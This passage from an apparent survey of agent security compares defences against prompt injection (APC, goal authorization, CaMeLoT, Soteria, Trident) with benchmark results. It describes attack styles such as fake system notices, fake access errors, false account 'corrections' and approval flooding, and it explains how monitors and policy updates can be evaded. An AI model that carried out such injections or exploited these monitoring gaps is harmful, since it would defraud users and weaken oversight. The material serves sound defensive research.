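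Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) at every step. The set of resources shrinks, the ceiling never rises, and each agent inherits the amount already used, so a child's blast radius can't include anything outside its parent's. The proof assumes that scores stay the same along the chain and that code keeps the running total correctly. It covers only a single chain, so to limit what two sibling subagents can do together, the system would also have to share or divide the budget between them, as L3M does with model calls.

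The second theorem, Composition Soundness, concerns forbidden outcomes such as leaking a document. It assumes that:

- every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types
- X contains such a pair for every forbidden outcome
- X stays the same throughout the session
- code checks actions one at a time, even when subagents work in parallel

Under these assumptions, no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The code refuses whichever action of the pair comes second, because the first is already in the history. Without the last assumption, two subagents could each pass the check before the system recorded the other's action.

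The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because someone has to think of every dangerous pair. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 0% to 39.9%. A list of pairs can also miss longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing its contents to another file, and sending that file through an internal channel. APC therefore also accepts ordered lists of three or more actions and blocks any action that would complete one, even if the agent did other things in between.

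Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden pair of actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. APC can lift the ban on specific pairs before the session starts, based on the task the user declares. The theorem then covers only the remaining pairs, so a session that allows this pair loses its guarantee against leaks by email.

### Testing APC against a hijacked model

A model that ignores an injection makes any defence look good. Muruaga avoided this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run after the agent's first legitimate call. The test used 609 combinations of AgentDojo user tasks and attacks:

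| Attack | Success without defence | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Deleting files or emails and similar destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The ban on certain combinations of actions stopped most of the attacks in the first row. The reductions in the other two rows came from a separate check that compares each action with the resources and action types declared for the task. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, APC couldn't distinguish an attacker's calendar event from legitimate writing because both counted as "write". The other four deleted files after reading, and the list of forbidden combinations didn't include that pair.

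Inserting a single call is a fair test of the enforcement code, but it doesn't cover attackers who mix their own calls with legitimate ones over many turns. APC also does little against attacks that need only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded with APC in place. An attacker can also have the agent read a document in one session and send it in another, because the history resets between sessions.

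The checks took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile, but they reduced the share of user tasks completed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, across 949 combinations of task and attack, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when code refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

APC's lists of combinations can't express the deployment rule. Forbidding "select unreviewed code" together with "route traffic" would block both runs, because recording a review doesn't remove the selection from the history. An ordered list has the same problem, since "select" still comes before "route" in the legitimate run. The deployment needs a rule that a later action can satisfy.

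### Authorizing new goals during a task

Zhu and Wang treat such rules as obligations and also check for changes of plan. Suppose the agent selects the unreviewed version, finds that production is still down, and adopts a new goal of getting production to respond, which leaves out the review. A system that checks only tool calls can't block anything until the agent tries to route traffic. Zhu and Wang instead require authorization for the new goal, so the code rejects it before any step towards it can run.

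The root grant in their design is a structured contract that a person or trusted service approves. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, forbidden states, resources, outstanding obligations, and the condition that marks the task as finished. When the planner proposes a goal, it must also list every way the work could continue. The planner's explanation in ordinary language carries no authority.

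Let t be the actions taken so far and L the set of permitted sequences, including their beginnings. Let Kₚ be the set of continuations still open to the parent goal and K the set for the new one. The central condition is

K ⊆ Kₚ ∩ t⁻¹L,

where t⁻¹L is the set of continuations that keep the whole sequence, including t, within L. After "select", that set contains "record review, route" but not "route" alone. The code therefore denies a goal that goes straight to routing. It also checks the following:

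- No continuation reaches a forbidden state.
- The new goal uses no resources beyond its parent's.
- Every obligation carries over unless trusted evidence shows that the agent has met it. The agent can't discharge the review by simply asserting that one took place.
- Finishing the new goal also satisfies the parent's condition for finishing. "Production responds" fails this check.
- The evidence refers to the current policy, state and plan.

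The code returns one of four answers. "Allow" activates the new goal, and "deny" rejects it. "Indeterminate" means that the code can't decide, and "reauthorize" means that something relevant has changed since the planner prepared its evidence. Work can proceed under the new goal only if the answer is "allow". The code then checks each action again just before the action takes effect.

Zhu and Wang proved that an agent under these rules never leaves the permitted sequences and that none of its actions causes a forbidden state. The proof assumes that every action with an outside effect passes through the checker, that the contract describes those effects correctly, and that the planner's list of continuations is complete. It also assumes one user and one root grant.

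They tested the design on 48 workflow templates, 24 of which take their structure from tasks in public benchmarks. Each template has a legitimate version and a version in which the plan drifts outside the task, making 96 cases. Every method completed all 48 legitimate cases, but they differed on the drifted ones:

| Method | Drifted cases stopped in time | Cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
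| List of permitted actions | 4 of 48 | 33 |
| Declared purpose at each step | 9 of 48 | 33 |
| Check of the final state | 4 of 48 | 33 |
| History and planned continuation | 37 of 48 | 0 |
| Full method | 48 of 48 | 0 |

Considering the history and the planned continuation together provided most of the benefit and was enough to prevent every forbidden state. The full method stopped 11 more cases. In five, the new goal expanded its resources, in five it relied on outdated evidence, and in one it combined parallel goals without listing every possible order of their steps.

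Zhu and Wang wrote the drifted cases themselves to break particular rules, and no language model proposed the goals. The results show that the code enforces the rules, but not how often real planners drift or how much useful replanning the code would block.

The method also requires someone to define every relevant state, action and effect in advance, and it handles only small tasks. The prototype accepts at most 64 goals, 256 continuations per goal and 64 actions per continuation. Parallel work can quickly exceed the limit on continuations. Two subagents with five independent steps each can interleave their work in 10!/(5!·5!) = 252 ways. With six steps each there are 924, so the code returns indeterminate and the work stops. Within the limits, checking a new goal takes a median of 0.08 milliseconds. Larger tasks would need a method that doesn't enumerate every order.

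### CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs

When a planner writes the whole plan in advance, as in CaMeL, code can check it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added this check to CaMeL and called the result CaMeLoT. In their main example, an agent works as a junior analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for attacks. The agent investigates alerts and may isolate a computer from the network, but only after requesting approval from the incident response team.

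CaMeL alone would discover a missing approval only when the program reached the isolation step, after it had paid for the whole investigation. A check on individual calls also can't enforce a rule that the agent must close every incident ticket it opens. If the agent forgets, there is no bad call to refuse. CaMeLoT handles both rules in four steps:

1. Code converts the planner's program into a state machine, with a state for each tool call and transitions for branches and loops.
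2. It labels each state with the tools already called and with whether each argument might come from an untrusted source.
3. A model checker, a program that explores every path through a state machine, tests the paths against the rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, code describes that path to the planner, which revises the program. This repeats until the plan passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

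No tool has run at this stage, so the feedback can't contain text from an attacker.

The rules use temporal logic, in which AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually on every path". The two rules from the example look like this:

```
AG( isolate_host -> approval_requested )
AG( create_ticket -> AF( resolve_ticket or escalate ) )
```

The first rule only establishes that the plan requests approval. The response team does not answer until the plan runs, so something else has to enforce the answer.

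Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules and seven unsafe plans, each of which broke one of them. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depended on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. Excluding 22 plans that failed to do the user's task under either system, the two systems made the same decision on 59 of the remaining 75. CaMeLoT therefore avoids running plans that would fail, but CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

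CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which lets it reject a plan that follows every security policy but leaves out part of the task. A model fills in fixed templates such as "B only after A", and ordinary code translates them into logical formulas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this method identified exactly the right set of state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Having models write the formulas directly was less reliable. GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid formulas for only 12 tasks.

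Some safe plans fail the check because the state machine leaves out the conditions on branches. Suppose a program requests approval if the host is important, and later isolates the host under the same condition. The model checker checks a path that skips the approval and then isolates the host, even though the program could never take that path. Values also count as untrusted if their trustworthiness isn't known in advance, which can cause more false alarms. Each false alarm usually requires one round of revision.

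### Soteria combines a checked plan with a monitor

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, keep the conditions. A Soteria plan is a graph of states, and each transition between them can call a tool and have a condition that determines when it applies. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the planner writes a plan that amounts to this:

```
look up the reservation
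calculate the hours since booking
if hours <= 24: cancel
otherwise:      refuse
```

The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Before any tool runs, Dafny, an automated program verifier, finds that the plan can reach the cancellation without this check. Soteria reports the broken rule to the planner, which had up to eight retries in the main tests. Verification covers three properties:

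- Every call meets the conditions for using its tool, such as a positive payment amount.
- The plan never reaches a point where no next step applies.
- Every path satisfies the policy, including rules about order and about where values come from.

Planners make more mistakes as plans get longer, so Soteria supplies verified sub-plans for standard procedures. For a request to cancel and refund, the planner only has to join two of them. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

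The executor is a model and might not follow the plan, so a monitor checks every proposed call against the history and the policy, and blocks calls that would break a rule. After a call is blocked, the executor can look in the plan for another way forward. In the default mode, the executor can take steps outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation, as long as they break no rule. A strict mode allows only the steps in the plan.

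He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, comprising airline and retail customer service from τ²-bench and file and terminal work from Toolathlon. They counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Results for two of the models were:

| Successful tasks | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, best alternative | 50.0% | 20.2% | 2.3% |
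| GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | 60.0% | 35.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best alternative | 56.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Across all models and benchmarks, Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 points, and none of its runs broke a rule. The lack of violations largely follows from the design, because the monitor enforced the same formal rules that He and colleagues used for scoring. On Toolathlon, the rules prevented some tasks from being finished. Ignoring violations, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the benchmark's tasks with no guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria.

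Adding the parts one at a time on the airline tasks shows how little verification did by itself:

| Successful airline tasks | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 46% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 60% | 62% |

An executor can still depart from a correct plan, but a monitor without a plan did no better. AgentSpec, an existing monitor that checks calls against rules, reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini 3 Flash. The gain seems to come from combining the two, since the monitor blocks a bad call and the plan shows the executor what to do next.

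The size of the gain is less certain for the smaller model. In five runs with only three planning retries, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria writes a new plan after every customer message, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

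Like the other designs, Soteria depends on people to get the rules right. A model drafted 24 to 41 rules for each benchmark, and He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark checking them. They still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results. Soteria's plans can't contain loops, and its proofs assume that each tool behaves as described. The tests included no attacker, so they don't show how the planner would behave if hostile text reached it between plans.

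## Replanning when untrusted content must shape the plan

Suppose Jane forwards an email from a caterer, and the user asks an agent to handle the requests in it. The email might contain an invoice, a question about allergies or a new delivery date, so a planner can't list the steps until something has read it. Fixing the plan beforehand, as CaMeL does, keeps outsiders from influencing the steps but rules out most tasks of this kind.

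Even a request with a clear goal can require a new plan. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent asked to plot last week's sales. The billing service replies that the address the agent planned to use no longer exists, so the agent has to read the new documentation, switch to the replacement and change how it parses the data. A planner could write a branch for this failure in advance only if it predicted it. Even then, an attacker who controls the service's reply could choose which branch runs.

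### Three degrees of dependence

Costa and colleagues' definition sorts tasks into those whose steps depend on data and those whose steps don't. *Trident* (Dasu, Avetisyan and colleagues, November 2026) grades the dependence by how much of the plan the request leaves to the content:

| Dependence | What the request settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every action | "Forward the caterer's email to Bob" |
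| Partial | The action, but not a condition or choice | "Confirm the booking if the email says the venue is free" |
| Partial | The subject, but not which actions to take or how many | The caterer's email |
| Full | Only where to look | "Do what this email says" |

When a plan depends only partly on untrusted content, a rule can limit what that content affects. For example, if the user asks the agent to confirm a booking if the venue is available, a policy can allow one confirmation and nothing else. An attacker who controls the email about availability can cause or prevent the confirmation, but can't add a payment.

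Full dependence removes that reference point. Suppose the email asks for a deposit and for the attendee list to go to an outside address. If the caterer wrote both lines, the user has asked for both, but if an attacker added the second, the user wants only the first. The request and the email are word for word the same in both cases, so a rule based only on these two texts must give the same answer each time. The usual defence, treating the email purely as data, blocks both actions. *ARGUS* (2026) points out that under this defence, the request to "do what Alice asked in her email" leaves the agent with nothing to do.

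To tell the two cases apart, the system needs information from another source, such as a trusted record of the caterer's bank account. Where an instruction appears sometimes helps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) notes that an instruction in a website's official interface is generally more reliable than one in a customer review. But location doesn't help when the attacker's line is in the same email the user told the agent to follow.

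The system can also ask the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this lets attackers target the user's judgement and tires users with approvals. The paper says the deepest open problem in the field is the lack of a principled account of which tasks can be made secure when their plans depend on untrusted content. Some cases can't be decided without the user. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report, which says to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. Running the script is relevant to the task but may also steal the developer's passwords. Even a perfect model can't infer from the request whether the developer accepts that risk.

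### Trident on the caterer's email

Trident doesn't rely on recognising the attacker's instruction. It restricts what the planner can learn from the email, and it settles the planner's permissions before any model reads the email. It uses three models with separate inputs:

- The **planner** sees the user's request, the tool definitions and the replies to its own earlier proposals, but never raw untrusted text.
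- The **data model** reads untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools.
- The **policy model** writes the rules for the task from the request, the tool definitions and the administrator's policy.

A reference monitor, which is ordinary code, checks the output of all three. It enforces several layers of policy:

| Layer | Source | Content in the caterer example |
|---|---|---|
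| Root policy | The administrator | Refuses payments to an account taken from an email and mail to an outside address taken from one |
| Task ceiling | The policy model | At most one payment, of up to $5,000, to a vendor on file, plus mail to Jane and the vendor's contact |
| Task policy | The policy model | At the start, read Jane's email and then reply to her |
| Templates | A prepared library, from which the policy model selects | Pay a vendor, or write to a vendor's contact, once a vendor record has supplied the details |

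Before the task starts, the monitor uses a solver to check that the task policy lies within the ceiling and the ceiling within the root policy. It makes this comparison twice, for the set of permitted calls A and for the set of permitted sequences L:

A(P_task) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

L(P_task) ⊆ L(P_ceiling) ⊆ L(P_root)

The order of calls matters because the task policy lets the agent reply to Jane only after it has read her email. The monitor also checks that every way of filling in a template stays within the ceiling. The task then runs as follows:

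1. The planner has a tool fetch the email. The monitor stores the text and gives the planner only a handle, which is a name for the stored value.
2. The planner sends the data model a form about the email. It asks whether there is an invoice, which of the three vendors on file sent it, what the amount is, and what a suitable reply would be.
3. The planner sees the answers to the first two questions. The amount and the drafted reply stay sealed behind handles.
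4. The planner looks up the named vendor, Panera, in the company's records. The record fills in the templates, so the agent may now make one payment to Panera's account and write to Panera's contact. No model takes part in this change.
5. The planner proposes the payment, the reply to the caterer and a confirmation to Jane. The monitor inserts the sealed values and checks each call.

If an attacker has put a different account number in the email, the data model may extract it and the planner may try to pay it. But the monitor has marked that value as untrusted, and the payment rule requires an account from a vendor record. The monitor blocks the payment without asking the user, and the planner is told only that the call failed. The monitor also blocks sending the attendee list to the outside address, for a similar reason. The amount is less protected because the rule accepts an untrusted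 amount up to the cap. An attacker could inflate the invoice to $5,000, though the money would go to Panera.

The user decides what to do when a call passes the root policy but not the rules for the task. For example, the caterer might ask for a second payment to cover minor damage. The user can approve that exact payment once or ask for a new rule. If the user asks for a rule, the policy model drafts it from the user's words, without seeing the email, and the monitor checks the draft against the root policy before the user confirms it.

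When every input to a call is trusted, the monitor approves the call on the user's behalf, even if it falls outside the task policy. The labels don't count influence that has already reached the planner through an answer, so a call can pass this check even if a false answer from the data model led the planner to propose it. Only the root policy can then block the call.

### Charging for answers in bits

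The monitor measures how much information from untrusted content reaches the planner in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits of an influence budget, β. In the form above, the invoice question uses 1 bit and the choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Sealed values use none of the budget because the planner doesn't receive them. A second budget, σ, covers feedback. Reporting whether a query or call succeeded uses 1 bit of σ if the result could depend on hidden data.

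The monitor deducts the same amount from the budget whatever the answer is. If the remaining budget can't cover a query's status, the query doesn't run. If the remaining budget can't cover the answer, the planner doesn't see it.

These budgets limit how many different runs an attacker can cause. An observable trace is the record of the planner's proposals, the replies it received and the calls that ran, without the contents of sealed values. For a given request, given responses from the user and fixed random choices by the models, everything an attacker could write produces at most

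2^(β+σ)

observable traces. The proof treats the run as a tree that branches at each charged reply. Suppose r bits remain and the next reply costs c. That reply has at most 2^c possible values, and each leaves r − c bits. If every branch then has at most 2^(r−c) endings, the tree has at most 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r. The same argument applies at every branch, back to the start, where r = β + σ. Dasu and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It assumes, among other things, that every tool correctly declares which data it reads and changes.

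With both budgets at zero, there is only one possible trace, so the attacker can't change the plan at all. With β = 1 and σ = 0 there are at most two, for instance one for an email with an invoice and one for an email without. With β = 3 and σ = 2 the limit is 2⁵ = 32. The caterer's form and payment fit within those budgets, and they actually allow only 10 traces:

- one in which the form fails
- three in which the form reports no invoice but names one of the three vendors
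- six in which the form reports an invoice from one of the three vendors and the payment then succeeds or fails

Real tasks use much more. On ReplanInject, a benchmark that Dasu and colleagues built for such tasks, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Budgets set at exactly those levels would give these limits:

| β | σ | Maximum number of traces |
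|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 19 | 5 | about 17 million |
| 26 | 10 | about 69 billion |

A limit of 17 million traces is weak evidence of safety when one harmful trace is enough. An administrator would also need budgets larger than these medians, since half of all runs exceed them. Dasu and colleagues suggest setting each budget to cover 95% of successful attack-free runs. Those budgets would be 39 to 88 bits of influence and 10 to 23 bits of feedback, which together allow at least 2⁴⁹ traces, or about 560 trillion.

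However, the same budgets leave little room for text. Between 24 and 36 bits can encode only five to seven random letters, so the planner's answers can't carry an arbitrary written instruction. The bound also excludes sealed values, so two emails with different bodies count as the same trace if the planner sends both from the same handle.

The bits add up partly because the monitor counts what a reply could reveal, even when it reveals less. In one sample run, the user asks the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the cheaper one that can deliver on time. An attacker has added a false account number to one of the offers. The monitor counts 2 bits for asking whether each supplier can meet the deadline and 2.8 bits for finding the winning supplier among six past transactions. The planner then pays the account listed in the user's payment history. The reply to the payment contains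 a list, and the monitor counts 6 bits for its length, more than for all the questions together.

Dasu and colleagues set the budgets too high to take effect in the main tests, so they credit the results to the sealed values, the policies and the user's review. When they replayed the recorded runs with a 32-bit cap on each budget, attack success with GPT-4.1 fell from 4.1% to 3.1% and task completion fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. For the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and task completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. These figures are estimates, because a planner that could see its budget running out might have asked fewer questions.

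Direct evidence shows that sealing kept attackers' text away from the planner. The models in an undefended agent and in Progent, which could read tool results, typically saw 376 to 400 of an injection's 428 characters. Trident's planner never saw a fragment longer than 46 characters, and the longer of the fragments it saw also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

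### ReplanInject and the choice of models

Older benchmarks rarely test this problem, so a defence that never replans can score well on them. Costa and colleagues find that 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data, while Li and colleagues count only six that need dynamic planning. The counts probably differ because some tasks have steps that vary in ways a planner can foresee.

ReplanInject has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. Two have no dependence on content, 40 have partial dependence and three have full dependence. In 18 of the partial tasks, the content decides which actions to take. The injection always sits inside text that the agent has to read. Each task has two attacker goals, and each goal comes in four styles:

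- a continuation of the text in its author's voice
- a fake system notice
- a fake access error whose suggested fix is the attack
- a message asking a policy updater to permit the attacker's call

Dasu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. They avoided the newest models because developers have trained those to resist this kind of injection. Researchers can't measure a defence's benefit if no attack succeeds without it, and even Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defence. Older models make each defence's effect easier to see, but the results don't show how much a current frontier model would gain. The study left out stronger attacks that do work on frontier models.

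### Results by model

Each defence that requests user approval has two attack success rates. One assumes a user who approves every request. The other assumes a careful user who rejects any request that names the target of the attacker's call, such as the attacker's account, and approves the rest. CaMeL and the standard version of FIDES don't request approval, but a second version of FIDES lets the user approve calls that fail its policy. In these tables, the first number in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second is for Sonnet 4.5.

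| ReplanInject, under attack | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed, everything approved | Attacks that succeed, careful user | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | – | – |
| FIDES | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% | – | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.19 / 1.46 |
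| Progent | 35.4% / 55.7% | 33.1% / 7.0% | 11.9% / 5.8% | 2.09 / 1.17 |
| Trident | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.91 / 1.18 |

| AgentDojo, under attack | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed, everything approved | Attacks that succeed, careful user | Requests per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% / 86.8% | 34.1% / 0.0% | – | – | $0.012 / $0.053 |
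| CaMeL | 46.4% / 50.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | – | – | $0.034 / $0.076 |
| FIDES | 26.8% / 39.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% | – | – | $0.025 / $0.100 |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0% / 83.9% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 0.0% | 0.65 / 0.77 | $0.026 / $0.117 |
| Progent | 64.0% / 85.1% | 4.6% / 0.0% | 1.4% / 0.0% | 1.27 / 1.06 | $0.028 / $0.100 |
| Trident | 64.0% / 82.4% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.55 / 0.58 | $0.119 / $0.144 |

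The two open-weight models ran either with no defence, with Progent or with Trident. In each pair of numbers, the first is for gpt-oss-120b and the second is for Gemma 4 31B. The attack figures for Progent and Trident assume a careful user.

| Under attack | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
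| No defence | 53.9% / 88.1% | 32.8% / 16.2% | 23.3% / 68.1% | 62.5% / 26.0% |
| Progent | 61.6% / 84.6% | 2.5% / 1.4% | 33.9% / 68.7% | 10.4% / 7.8% |
| Trident | 73.3% / 84.4% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 55.2% / 74.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

When the user approved every request, 4.8% of ReplanInject attacks on Trident succeeded with gpt-oss-120b and 3.9% with Gemma. On AgentDojo, Trident made 0.52 requests to the user per run with gpt-oss-120b and 0.47 with Gemma, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for Progent.

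Trident is the most expensive option. On ReplanInject it cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.012 to $0.102 for Progent and $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. CaMeL cost $0.063 with GPT-4.1 and $0.120 with Sonnet 4.5, and FIDES with approvals cost $0.038 and $0.115. Trident runs averaged 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5, almost all of it spent waiting for the models.

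### Why fixed plans complete so few tasks

CaMeL completed its task in 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, counting runs with and without an attack. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. FIDES without approvals fails for a related reason. Its policy blocks the next step because the planner had to read untrusted text to choose it.

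Part of the gap comes from how the test treated approvals. A refusal ends a CaMeL run, while Trident's user could approve a refused call. Adding approvals to FIDES raised its completion rate under attack from 3.3% to 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5, above Trident's 64.4%. But the guarantee in Costa and colleagues' paper doesn't cover calls that a user has approved. FIDES's planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of these runs, and after that only the user could stop an injected tool call. Under Trident, an approved call must still pass the root policy.

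FIDES's lead came entirely from the 18 tasks where the content decides which actions to take. On those tasks, it consulted the user about twice per run. On the other 27 tasks, the two systems were nearly equal, at 88.6% for FIDES and 89.5% for Trident. When Dasu and colleagues counted only runs that needed at most one approval, Trident was slightly ahead overall with Sonnet 4.5, at 57.3% to 54.7%, and well ahead with GPT-4.1, at 48.1% to 31.1%.

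Dasu and colleagues designed both Trident and ReplanInject, so an independent benchmark is useful. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, whose 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks all require replanning. Its tasks average 7.1 steps and offer 33 tools, compared with 3.5 and 20 on AgentDojo. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that says to log in first. CaMeL and DRIFT, which depend heavily on their initial plans, lost much of their usefulness. Agents using filters that look for injected instructions did even worse, completing almost no tasks because the filters mistook the helpful instructions for malicious ones. Li and colleagues didn't test Trident, so its results still come only from its developers.

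### How policy updates let attacks through

Progent completes more of these tasks than CaMeL because its policy can grow during the task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because legitimate and malicious requests for more authority arrive in the same tool results. In their example, Alice's email justifies adding permission to post on Slack, but an attacker uses a later email to try to add permission to forward the inbox.

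Progent's solver correctly identifies each expansion but can't determine whether the user wants it. When the user approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Refusing every expansion automatically would prevent this, and it was the most secure automatic option that Shi and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. But the agent in their example would then have to stop after reading Alice's email.

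Even with a careful user, 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks succeeded. In those runs, no request named the target of the attacker's call before it went through. A request to expand a policy can be much broader than the call that later uses it. For example, a user who agrees to let the agent send payments may never see the account number. Each Trident request covers a single call with all its arguments filled in, so it would include the account number. Trident offers rule changes only when the user asks for one.

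### Where Trident still fails

Trident completed every run of the two tasks that don't depend on content. In the 18 tasks where the content determines the actions, it completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. Dasu and colleagues examined 48 failed runs that used GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 4.5. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the data model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too soon. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident had sealed. Sealing may have contributed to other failures, though, since a planner that can't read an email is less likely to notice a wrong answer about it.

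The three fully dependent tasks had the highest attack success when the user approved everything, at 13.9% to 27.8%, as expected from the argument about identical texts. The attacker's instruction appears in the data model's output among the email's requests, and nothing in the user's request contradicts it. Most of Trident's other failures under this condition were on tasks where the content determines the actions. These results show that much of the protection depends on what the user approves.

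Dasu and colleagues also wrote attacks specifically against Trident. The most successful presented the attacker's account number as a correction to a payment the user had requested, and it succeeded in 10.0% of runs when the user approved everything. In each case the user would have seen the false number, but would have needed to know the correct one to recognise it as false. Another attack tried to overwhelm the user with approval requests, but the average stayed at about 0.9 per run.

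In ReplanInject runs under attack, the attacker's call appeared in 5.7% to 8.8% of Trident's approval requests, so a user would approve at least ten legitimate requests for every malicious one. If users approved one in ten of the malicious requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. If they approved two-thirds, as Yan's participants did with out-of-scope actions, about 2% to 3% would succeed.

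On ReplanInject, careful root policies did little to reduce this reliance on the user, although they can refuse more calls outright. Dasu and colleagues replaced their hand-written policies with generic ones that allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, requests to the user rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run, and attack success when every request was approved rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. Gaps in a root policy can still let attacks through. The only AgentDojo attack that succeeded against Trident even with a careful user was an instruction to open a web page, which the root policy for Slack allowed in any task.

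Trident doesn't check whether an email is true, so a false statement can lead the planner to choose a permitted but harmful action or produce a misleading summary. Its guarantees also don't cover confidentiality. For instance, an outsider can find out whether the user has a free slot by sending an invitation and waiting for the agent to accept it.

The same approach can cover subagents if they all share one monitor, one root policy and one pair of budgets. Dasu and colleagues tested a coordinator that delegated work to specialists, with sealed values passed between them as handles. The tests used GPT-4.1, and the only attack was the fake system notice. With Trident, the agents completed 55.6% of attacked runs, the same as a single agent, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything. Without a defense, they completed 45.6% of attacked runs, and 36.7% of attacks succeeded.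 The undefended specialists' reports carried injected text to the coordinator in 17 of 90 runs. With Trident, the only text in the reports that matched the injection was a set of booking dates that the user had supplied.

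## Model judgment and fixed checks compared

Trident gives some decisions to code, some to models that receive only part of the evidence, and the rest to the user. Most of the designs so far divide decisions similarly but differ in which errors they allow. A fixed check fails when nobody wrote the right rule, while a model can be inconsistent and fail on a case it previously got right.

### The case for fixed checks

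Code that tests whether a recipient is on a list gives the same answer whatever an attacker's email contains, because it never reads the email. Developers can prove properties of such code in advance, and an auditor can later see which rule blocked a call. Developers can only sample a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the model that reviews Claude Code's actions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, and Apollo tried new attacks. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

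Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what a fixed check adds to a model's own resistance. Hagverdiyev recorded each request and sent the identical request to a service under four kinds of authorization, because an agent that is run again for each policy may propose a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next. One kind allowed any action on any resource, and the other three allowed only the actions and resources that the task needed.

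The test covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With broad authorization, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the models' decisions led to a harmful action. With any of the three narrow kinds of authorization, no decision led to a harmful action, and the service refused no permitted request. The models made the same requests in both cases, so they were equally compromised.

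The zero is unsurprising because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct scope for each scenario and every attack needed something outside it. The agents' reactions to a refusal are more informative. Depending on the model, their next move was safe in 54% to 100% of cases, although doing nothing counted as safe and nobody checked whether they finished the task.

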